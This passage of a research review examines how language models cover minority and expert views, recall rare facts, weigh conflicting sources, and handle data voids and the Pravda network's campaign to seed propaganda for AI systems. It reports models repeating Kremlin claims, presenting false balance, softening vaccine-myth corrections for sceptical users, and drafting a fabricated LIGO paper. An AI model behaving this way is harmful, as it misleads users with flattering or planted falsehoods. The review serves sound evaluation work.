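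Wright and colleagues then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, the formula from ecology that Hodel and West used to count models. It is D = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If 50 different claims are made equally often, D is 50.

Suppose beekeepers in one region ask an assistant why their bees are dying. It blames a mite 70% of the time, a pesticide 20% and a fungus 10%. D is about 2.2, so the answers are as varied as if the assistant had given 2.2 causes equally often. A new version blames the mite 60% of the time, the pesticide 20%, the fungus 10% and phone masts 10%. D rises to about 3.0, even if phone masts don't kill bees.

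A fair comparison also needs samples that are equally complete. After a few hundred prompts, a repetitive model has produced nearly every claim it ever will, while a more varied one still has many rare claims left. Comparing the same number of claims from each would understate the difference. Wright and colleagues estimate how complete a sample of *n* claims is from the number of groups that contain one claim (*f*₁) or two (*f*₂):

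V = 1 − (*f*₁ / *n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂).

If 100 claims include 20 that appear once and 10 that appear twice, V is about 0.80, so the next claim has roughly a one in five chance of being new. The researchers randomly removed claims from the more complete samples until every model's V matched the lowest.

### More varied than before, but less varied than the web

Wright and colleagues tested models released over three years and found that diversity rose in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, showed the largest increases. This is some evidence against the fear that models are becoming steadily more alike, although the study includes no models released after August 2025.

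GPT-5 had the highest average diversity of any model, at 2,621, but pages found through Google scored about 19% higher, at 3,110. Retrieval raised the average model's score from about 940 to about 1,600.

Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same typical statements. A model can store a rare claim but hardly ever mention it, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that larger models retain more rare facts.

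The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local-language articles better for any. Some of this is to be expected because the prompts were in English, but a person who asks in English about an event in Brazil or Russia may never see what only local writers have recorded.

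The comparison with the web needs care. Wright and colleagues searched Google from the United States for only the name of each topic, such as "democracy", and collected up to 40 pages. Hardly anyone reads that many, so the figure of 3,110 overstates what an ordinary searcher learns. It also understates what the web contains, because 40 pages are a small sample, so the researchers treat the gap as a minimum.

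The study also didn't check whether the claims were true. Some of the extra variety on the web is probably error or trivia, and so is some of the variety in the models' answers. Every topic had a reasonably good Wikipedia article, and none was about Alzheimer's disease or a link between vaccines and autism. The study is good evidence that answers contain a narrower range of claims than web pages do, but it doesn't show whether the missing claims include credible minority views.

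### What a model says by default and what it says when asked

One way to keep errors from counting is to start with a list of valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define coverage as the share of that list that a model produces. If A is the set of valid answers and A′ the set of answers a model gives, then

coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|.

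In their main experiment, they asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions, such as a physicist, poet or chemist, and used Wikipedia's lists as A. Each model responded to each prompt 100 times. Together, the models named 70 of the 1,077 listed physicists, or 6%. Coverage of the other professions ranged from 2% for composers to 24% for women philosophers. Asked for a short article about a physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times. Raising the models' randomness setting changed the prose but had little effect on who they wrote about.

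Models gave more varied answers when asked to. In ten separate responses to the same prompt, they named an average of 2.9 different valid people. When a user stayed in one conversation and kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?", the average over ten responses rose to 8.2. Asking for ten people at once also helped, but less.

Both numbers matter to the dispute over how assistants should present dissent. People who want users to weigh the arguments themselves can point out that users can often get the alternatives by asking one more question. But a user who doesn't know that specialists disagree about Alzheimer's has no reason to ask for another theory. Most people get the model's default answer, and the figure for default answers is the one that matters if we judge the answers given to a million users together.

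Asking a model for more answers also produces more mistakes. Kirsten and colleagues ran 100 rounds in which they told models to avoid every name already given. They judged 71% of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5, to be invalid. One was Aristotle, given as a well-known woman philosopher. A user who keeps asking for another cause of Alzheimer's may eventually get one that no researcher believes in.

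A list of physicists also differs from a list of theories. Any physicist on the list is an equally valid choice, so an assistant misleads nobody by picking Hawking over a less famous colleague. A short article has room for only one person, while a good answer about Alzheimer's can explain three theories. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that some of the apparent loss of variety after models are tuned to be helpful occurs because the tuned models write longer answers, which combine information that the untuned models spread over several. A study that measures only how much answers differ from one another can therefore miss the variety within each answer.

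### Asking people whether an answer represents their view

OvertonBench scores individual answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable at a given time. The test has 60 questions about politics and personal values, such as whether the government should tighten gun laws. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, collected the views from 1,208 Americans, a sample resembling the country's population.

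Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then voted on whether they agreed with each of at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one view. Participants also read eight models' answers and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. An answer covers a view if the group holding that view gives it an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the average share of views its answers cover.

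The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left most groups feeling poorly represented. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it still raises the score to only 0.69.

The voting on gun laws produced six views. An answer that covers only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), scores 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each view by how many people hold it, which gives this answer 0.66. The weighted score is closer to the rule of due weight, but leaving out a small minority view barely lowers it. In the example of 200 specialists, an answer that named only the faulty gene would have a weighted score of 0.8.

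A perfect score may be impossible, because people who want guns banned and people who want no limits on them would both have to feel mostly represented by the same few paragraphs. Nobody has reported how well a skilled human writer would do. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) uses a more realistic standard for creative tasks by comparing models with a second group of people. When the task was to think of new uses for everyday objects, one sample of people had ideas similar to 89% of another sample's. The best of five models with downloadable weights reached 62%, and the models fell furthest behind on the most unusual ideas.

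Yang and colleagues also measured the opposite problem, output unlike anything in the human sample. Raising the models' randomness setting increased the average share of human ideas the models covered from 21% to 50%, but lowered the share of the models' ideas that fell within the human range from 97% to 92%. People scored 90% on the same measure, so an idea outside the range isn't necessarily bad. Still, the result shows why a test should report what an answer adds as well as what it leaves out.

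Ratings of how well an answer represents someone can also be misleading on factual questions, because a person may give a low rating to an answer that describes their view accurately and then explains why it is wrong. If the view is that vaccines cause autism, a low rating is a sign that the assistant answered well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle.

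Political neutrality doesn't guarantee coverage, since a bland answer may offend nobody and still leave out most positions. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that models people judged more neutral tended to cover somewhat fewer views.

### Can a model do the scoring?

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human results, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

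That figure overstates how well the automated judge ranks models. In each test, the researchers replaced people's ratings of one model with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so those seven stayed in the same order relative to one another. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores in the December 2025 version of the paper gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. People ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet seventh, and the judge ranked it first. The scores are close together, so small errors can move a model several places. Still, a developer who used the judge to choose the model with the widest coverage could easily pick the wrong one.

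Models also have trouble recognizing separate views in a text. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark made from Reddit discussions and structured debates on the website Kialo, found that leading models counted too many viewpoints and misread concessions. A sentence such as "plaques do appear in many healthy people, but treatment trials suggest that amyloid still matters" concedes a point to critics of the amyloid hypothesis without taking their side. An automated judge could wrongly count that sentence as a presentation of the critics' view.

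### Views from Reddit and book reviews

PluralEval compares answers with opinions from existing Reddit discussions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 threads on subjective questions, split the comments into individual opinions and grouped the ones that matched. A model then judges which of these opinions an answer expresses.

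Their most useful finding is that answers covered fewer opinions once the user had revealed a belief. If the same happens with scientific questions, someone who writes "I'm sure amyloid is a dead end, so what causes Alzheimer's?" would hear about fewer theories than someone who just asks for the cause. A test with only neutral questions would miss this.

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the method mostly recorded whether an opinion appeared, not how many people held it, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the matching was reliable. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had run further checks and that their findings held. They agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

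Counting how often each view appears can reveal a problem that measuring coverage alone would miss. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared human-written and model-written reviews of the same books. Across many reviews, some models came close to covering the whole range of perspectives, but rarer perspectives appeared much less often than in the human reviews. Similarly, an assistant could mention the infection theory of Alzheimer's in only one of a thousand answers and still get a perfect coverage score.

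### How summaries treat minority opinions

A model can also drop a view it has just read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 models summarize what members of the public wrote about policy and technology. For two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers gave each model 1,000 opinions. Since the models were given every opinion, rare training data and poor retrieval can't explain any omissions.

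To identify minority opinions, the researchers asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and used software to pick out the most unusual responses. The summaries represented both groups less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, representation of people who thought they were in a minority was up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. For the unusual responses, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was no more than 0.002, so the small size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

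Fewer than 10% of the people in either group were in both. One participant who was unsure about tariffs felt out of step, although many others had written much the same thing. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was very unusual, but didn't feel part of a minority.

The gaps are small, and a model scored the summaries. The researchers had trained it on ratings from 3,600 people because general-purpose models agreed poorly with human raters, with correlations below 0.4. The trained model's correlation was about 0.48, which is still moderate. It might give unusual opinions low scores partly because it has trouble detecting them in a summary, and picking people at random wouldn't reveal that.

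The unusual responses resemble minority expert positions more closely. An Alzheimer's researcher who suspects a virus is involved may agree with colleagues about most of the symptoms but disagree about the mechanism. If a model reduces that reasoning to "other researchers question the role of amyloid", the reader learns that someone disagrees but not why. Feeling outnumbered is a much weaker sign of a minority view, since a researcher can feel isolated while holding a common one.

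### Training models to cover more views

Developers can train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from a collection of social situations, each with several perspectives that a model had written and people had reviewed. During training, a small model wrote several responses to each situation. Software matched the perspectives in each response one-to-one with those on the list and rewarded the model for

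- the share of the listed perspectives it covered,
- the share of its own perspectives that didn't repeat one another, and
- following the required format.

One-to-one matching stops a model from earning credit more than once for rewording the same perspective. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 16.6, or 27.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without being asked. A version with half as many parameters improved almost as much.

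This shows that developers can change what a model offers by default, at least for everyday moral questions. Using the same reward for scientific questions would be risky because it doesn't penalize a perspective that matches nothing on the list, and the second part of the reward increases if that perspective differs from the others. A model trained this way to explain why bees are dying could list phone masts as a cause without lowering its score. The matching also relies on sentence similarity, which can confuse a claim with its opposite, although Fu and colleagues tuned their software for the task.

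### Public opinions and expert positions

None of these methods quite measures whether answers cover minority expert views. Wright and colleagues count claims, and Kirsten and colleagues count names and mathematical proofs. OvertonBench and PluralEval count opinions held by the public. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 on representing human disagreement in models and related subjects. Only four met their criteria for testing whether a system covers a range of views that people support, and all four used the views of people in general as the standard.

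Public opinion is the right standard for answers about gun laws, but not for answers about the cause of Alzheimer's. Most people have no opinion about tau, so a survey might find groups who blame old age, genes or diet, and an assistant could cover them all without mentioning any of the critics who published in *Brain*. On vaccines, the same method would require every answer to represent a belief that researchers have rejected.

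Wu and Bodhwani also explain why coverage isn't enough, and pair it with validity, the share of an answer's views that people actually support. If an answer gives five views and three of them are on a list of four, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Adding five made-up views would leave coverage at 75% but reduce validity to 30%. They recommend recording who proposed each view, who judged it defensible and where those judges disagreed.

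### A test based on expert surveys

A better test for assistants would start by surveying qualified researchers, separately and anonymously. For each disputed question, they would say how likely they think each explanation is and whether the evidence for it deserves a reply. A view would go on the list of views to cover if, say, at least 5% of them favoured it and most of the others thought its evidence deserved a reply. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so the testers should report results for several. Researchers who hold each minority view would briefly summarise it and name their best evidence.

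The test would then give every answer three scores. The omission score is the share of the experts' views that the answer leaves out. For the overstatement score, the testers would ask readers of the answer what share of experts hold each view, compare their estimates with the survey, and add up the percentage points by which readers overestimate support for minority and unsupported views. The third score is the share of the views in the answer that aren't on the experts' list.

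Suppose 70 of 100 bee researchers blame the mite, 20 the pesticide and 10 the fungus, and none takes phone masts seriously. The table compares three possible answers, with invented but plausible figures for what readers would infer. The diversity column uses each cause's share of the text as a proxy for its share of the claims.

| Answer | Hill–Shannon diversity | Views omitted | Overstatement | Unsupported views |
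|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mite only | 1.0 | 67% | 0 points | 0% |
| Mite, pesticide and fungus, in proportion | 2.2 | 0% | 5 points | 0% |
| All three and phone masts, in equal space | 4.0 | 0% | 45 points | 25% |

Readers of the last answer assume that each cause has the support of a quarter of experts. They overestimate support for the pesticide by 5 percentage points, the fungus by 15 and phone masts by 25. This answer scores highest on Hill–Shannon diversity, and it scores the same as the proportional answer on coverage alone.

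The testers shouldn't combine the scores into one number. People who want assistants to state the expert consensus will worry most about overstating the dissent, while those who want users to weigh the dissent will worry most about omitting it. An average would hide how much weight the testers gave each error. It would also let a company improve its result by fixing whichever problem was easiest.

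About half the questions should have settled answers, so that a model can't do well by mentioning dissent everywhere. On whether vaccines cause autism, the experts' list would contain one view, and a plain "no" with the evidence would cover it. An answer that presented a link as a serious possibility would lose points both for overstatement and for including an unsupported view. An answer shouldn't lose points for mentioning the claim in order to correct it.

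To decide whether an answer covers a view, testers could ask people who hold that view, as OvertonBench does. They should ask whether the answer states the position and its evidence accurately, not whether these people feel represented. For the amyloid hypothesis, critics and defenders would each check what the assistant says about their own side. Automated judges could take over some of this work once their ratings matched the experts' on views unfamiliar to the judges. Specialists should also write answers of the same length as the assistant's, since nobody knows how many views a good 200-word answer can explain.

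A tester needs to ask each question many times and in several phrasings, including some that reveal what the user believes, and to follow up by asking for other explanations. If an assistant mentions the infection theory in 2% of its answers, a tester would need 149 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A thousand answers would also show which theories reach users as a group and which ones hardly anyone hears about.

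The surveys would be the hardest part. They cost money, many specialists won't reply, and one large drug trial can change a field's opinion within months. The organizers would also have to decide who is qualified, and a field's critics may suspect that the criteria were chosen to exclude them. Publishing the criteria and showing how the scores change under a broader definition of "qualified" would at least let the critics check. Surveying specialists on a few dozen well-chosen questions every year or two would be enough to compare the main assistants.

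## How models weigh sources that disagree

Surveys of experts could show that an assistant leaves out the infection theory of Alzheimer's disease, but not why. Its model may have stored the theory but be unable to recall it. Its search may have missed the relevant papers, or the assistant may have found one and then relied on a different source.

When sources are scarce or disagree, an assistant can ignore a good source that few people read or rely on a bad one. Suppose the only page about why the trout died in a lake is by a retired biologist who tested the water, and the only page about a secret weapons laboratory in the next valley is by someone who made it up. Both pages have few readers and few links, and no other page contradicts them. An assistant that relies on such pages will repeat the story about the laboratory, while one that rejects them will leave out the biologist's results.

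### Rare facts in model memory

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models store most facts that few people write about but often can't recall them. Researchers have often assumed that models don't learn these facts, because training adjusts a model's weights less for them.

The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text leading up to the fact and seeing whether it could complete the passage. They then tested whether it could recall the fact without the article by asking about it in different words and in both directions. For example, a model may have stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to name the band when asked which one played its first gig there.

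GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Leading models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for the rare facts. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. A user who gets a quick answer may therefore miss a fact that the same model would have recalled if it had reasoned first.

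Developers usually train models on Wikipedia, so these results reveal little about claims that appear only on a few obscure sites. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used rarer material, searching web pages that a standard training-data filter rejects as low quality to find pairs that contradicted each other. They kept 1,094 questions for which authoritative sources elsewhere supported both answers. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27.

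Thirty-two models answered without searching. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52% of the questions and only one for 45%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both about 5% of the time. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both.

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in a large collection of web text supported each account. Models were more likely to give at least one correct answer when more pages supported the more common account. But whether they gave both answers depended mainly on coverage of the rarer account. An increase of one standard deviation in that coverage was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. If the same pattern holds for theories as for dates, writing more about amyloid will help models answer questions about Alzheimer's without making them more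 likely to mention infections.

A second account isn't always worth including. Mother Teresa was baptised on August 27, which probably explains why some sources give that date as her birthday, so an answer that gives only August 26 doesn't mislead anyone. The test is still good evidence that recent models tend to recall the common account of a rare fact and omit the other.

### Why searching only partly helps

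An assistant that searches for a rare fact instead of relying on memory still has to find it. Badhe and colleagues report that retrieval systems also tend to favour documents about well-known subjects, and that models have trouble reasoning about passages that conflict. Even when a model is given the right information, it may not use it well. In one study that Badhe and colleagues describe, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases although the prompt included the patient's relevant symptoms.

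The assistant must also detect when it needs to search. According to research that Badhe and colleagues cite, a model's accuracy falls much faster than its confidence as facts become rarer. A system that searches only when its model's confidence is low will therefore answer some obscure questions from memory and get them wrong.

### Government first, individuals last

A search that does find a rare source will often find better-known pages that contradict it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the name of a source affects which claim a model accepts. They used facts about invented people, buildings and events, so that the 13 models, all with downloadable weights, couldn't answer from memory. Each of 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose between the two versions, first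 with no sources named and then with a source above each table. The researchers calculated

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the version in table A. Suppose a model is undecided, at 50%. If naming a government registry as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B raises A to 62%, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

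Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They also favoured a claim with any named source over one with none. An academic title made only a slight difference.

Some of this is sensible. The tables contained no evidence, so someone who knows only that a civil registry gives one birth date and an anonymous account gives another should go with the registry. Popularity is a worse guide, since a newspaper with a million readers can still get a birth date wrong. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they don't recommend the ranking they found. They point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the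 official account.

The models also rarely treated the question as unanswerable. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

Users also can't reliably find out how a model weighs sources by asking it. The researchers compared the sources that models favoured when answering with the ones they called more credible when asked directly. In 38 of the 195 comparisons, the model significantly favoured one kind of source in its answers but named the other as more credible.

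### Repeating a claim

Copies of a claim shouldn't count as extra evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule by giving them conflicting claims from a government agency, the source the models had favoured most, and from social media users. They presented the users' version in three ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference |
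|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6 points |

All 13 models stayed with the government's version when there was one table, but switched to the social media version in both cases with two tables. A second copy of the text therefore added about 30 points, whoever had posted it, while a second person who agreed added only about 5. By Goldman's reasoning, only the second person should matter.

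The researchers told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. Researchers copied a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained the copy to give the same probabilities when given a table twice as the unchanged original gave when given it once. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source contradicted a claim with no source. The model's preference for the government source also fell, from about 30 points to 21. The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect carried over to kinds of source that the model hadn't trained on.

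On the real web, a system would also have to distinguish copied claims from independent findings, and a model that has learned to discount repetition might wrongly discount the independent findings too. Copies are harder to recognise when the wording differs, as it often does on pages that AI has rewritten from other pages.

### A lone correct source

If models behave the same way on real questions, a lone correct source is at a disadvantage in almost every respect. The retired biologist is an individual with few readers, and nobody has repeated the results. If a local newspaper wrongly blames the trout deaths on a heatwave and four other sites copy the story, a model would tend to report the heatwave. Training the model to ignore repetition would remove the advantage of the four copies, but it would still favor the newspaper over the biologist.

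The biologist may fare better in practice, because a real page can contain more than a claim and a name. Water samples, dates and measurements would give a model evidence to assess, and Schuster and colleagues deliberately left such evidence out. The models they tested also answered without reasoning first, and none had more than 72 billion parameters, so today's leading assistants may do better. The experiment shows which sources models tend to favor when they have little other evidence, but it doesn't measure how often assistants get such cases wrong.

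These tendencies can conflict, as with the CDC's 2025 page on autism and vaccines. A model's preference for government sources favours the CDC's claim that whether vaccines cause autism is an open question, while its preference for repeated claims favours the many other pages that report no link. Its answer could depend on how many of those pages the search returns along with the CDC's.

### Data voids

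Researchers call a topic with few good web pages a data void. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019. A search for an obscure rumour returns whatever pages mention it, and often only the people spreading the rumour have written about it. An assistant that searches the web has the same problem.

A narrow question about vaccines and autism can be a data void, even though thousands of good pages answer the broader question of whether one causes the other. Suppose a website claims that a named laboratory found aluminium from a particular batch of vaccine in the brains of autistic children. No reputable source mentions the laboratory, so a search for its name finds only that site and others that copy it.

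An assistant can handle this by widening the search to aluminium and autism, where it will find the Danish study, and by saying that it found no independent support for the story about the laboratory. Similarly, it could say of the trout, "The only account I found is by a retired biologist who tested the water." This tells the user about the biologist's results without presenting them as established.

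### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to influence AI answers by flooding the web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, says the network published 3.6 million articles that year to influence AI models rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

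For that report, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, refuted them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly. According to the AI Incident Database, one question was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" The premise was false, since Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network.

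Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for choosing obscure ones meant to get past chatbots' safeguards. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Their version of the Truth Social question was the neutral "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

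All 34 citations of the Pravda network came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had mostly ignored, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three other questions concerned well-known claims that journalists had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because they find no better sources, not because Russia has successfully groomed them.

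The researchers are probably right that the network has had little effect on well-covered topics. But data voids and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it aims for them, and flooding the web should work best on topics nobody else has written about. The study does little to show that the network is harmless on those topics.

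Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site, so those errors must have come from somewhere else or from pages it didn't credit. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without endorsing its claims, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". This false balance could easily leave a reader thinking that the weapons laboratories might exist.

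Propaganda can also reach sources that models favour. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network's sites are cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the fact-checks that users add to posts on X. Some developers now remove the network from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains. This keeps a model from learning the network's claims during training, but the model can still find them when it searches.

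### Audits in 2026

The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 52% of the answers refuted the claims, about one in six supported or amplified them, and 31% used them without mentioning their source. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

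The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses websites for disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news had hardly covered. In October, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that each model repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. The share of answers containing a false claim may be lower, because the 70% also includes contested claims.

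*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in December in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda far less than earlier research had suggested, especially when asked about Ukraine in general. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher figures mainly to small samples of questions and models.

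The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. Suppose that 1% of people's questions about the war fall into a data void, and that assistants repeat a false claim in 70% of their answers to those and 1% of their answers to the rest. The overall rate is

0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.7%.

Auditors would correctly report 70% if they tested data voids and less than 2% if they tested typical questions. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many real questions fall into a data void. The companies could publish that figure from their records without revealing what any individual user asked.

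For most users, then, the risk seems low on well-known topics but rises steeply for unusual questions, where a little-known source is also most likely to have the only good answer. Blocking known propaganda sites, as GDI suggests, would help without hurting the biologist, as long as the list contains only sites that somebody has investigated. Blocking every little-known site would exclude the biologist along with the propaganda.

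### An assistant with ten fringe papers

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) in effect built a data void on purpose. They made two custom versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, with papers from viXra, an online archive that accepts work outside mainstream science. One version had ten papers on gravitational waves, and the other had ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this number but have no accepted theory that explains its value.

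Each assistant had instructions to treat its ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Neither assistant could search the web. Two physicists then scored their answers and those of ordinary GPT-5.1 out of ten.

The custom assistant averaged 1.4 on six questions about gravitational waves, and the ordinary model averaged 7.9. Both were also asked whether the fine-structure constant can be written as an exact formula. The ordinary model answered that no valid formula exists, and two physicists scored it 7 and 8. The custom assistant answered that several do, and both physicists gave it zero. Its answer reads like a competent literature review. It describes formulas built from π, the golden ratio and a constant from chaos theory as "independent but mutually consistent". A novice looking for agreement among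 experts would have taken this as evidence of it, but the formulas' inventors explain the number in quite different ways.

The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. The experiment shows that a model will write just as fluently from bad sources as from good ones, and that a layperson may be unable to tell the difference. Collins and his non-physicist colleagues say they couldn't have. The deception also took little work, since choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic and nobody had to retrain the model.

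The custom assistants in the experiment were following instructions, so their answers don't show that an ordinary assistant would treat viXra as reliable. The ordinary model's high marks suggest that GPT-5.1 does well without such instructions. Collins and colleagues say there is currently no reason to think anyone would come across an assistant like the custom ones. The realistic danger is that a clinic, company or campaign group builds an assistant from its own documents and doesn't tell users where the answers come from. A clinic that sells an unproven treatment for Alzheimer's could do this in a few days.

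To learn how an assistant judges fringe work, researchers would have to remove the instructions, give it mainstream and fringe papers together, and see which ones it followed. They could also vary the proportion, for example by giving it ten fringe papers and one good one, to test whether it follows the claim repeated most often.

Another of their trials is closer to normal use, with the user as the bad source. They asked several ordinary models to write a paper announcing that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole merging with a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun. Neutron stars can't be much heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the models objected. None pointed out that the black hole was also too heavy for LIGO to detect.

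### Users who doubt the consensus

A user can also express an opinion without supplying false facts. Developers worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If a user doubts that vaccines are safe, a sycophantic model might describe a settled question as a debate.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 135,000 answers from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, while others stated a common myth that the model should correct. To each prompt, Cheon added a sentence that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, then measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or suggest two equal sides.

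None of the models fell back on false balance when discussing climate change. Llama used nearly three times as much consensus language with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen used somewhat more but softened its tone, and Mistral barely changed. A user's concern alone had almost no effect, so the models were responding to doubt and not just to emotion.

Mistral may have stayed steady simply because it hardly registered the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best ones were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. When the user kept pressing over five turns, Mistral began to respond more forcefully.

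The results for vaccines were less reassuring. With sceptical users, Llama still stated facts about vaccines a little more firmly, but it corrected vaccine myths less firmly. The drop was less than half the size of the rise on climate myths, and Qwen showed no such reversal. Llama's drop still matters, because parents who sound convinced of a myth most need a clear correction.

Llama's answers about climate change also shifted as conversations grew longer. By the fifth turn, it corrected myths more strongly than at the start but stated basic facts more weakly. Cheon tested this with only a modest number of questions, so the pattern needs confirming.

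All three models are far smaller than those behind today's main assistants, and Cheon leaves open whether the results apply to leading models. The 2026 propaganda audits cover newer models, but they measure how models handle false claims, not how they respond to a doubtful user over several turns. A developer could repeat the experiment on a current assistant in a few days, but would need a better measure, because counting assertive phrases can't show whether an answer is accurate or likely to persuade.

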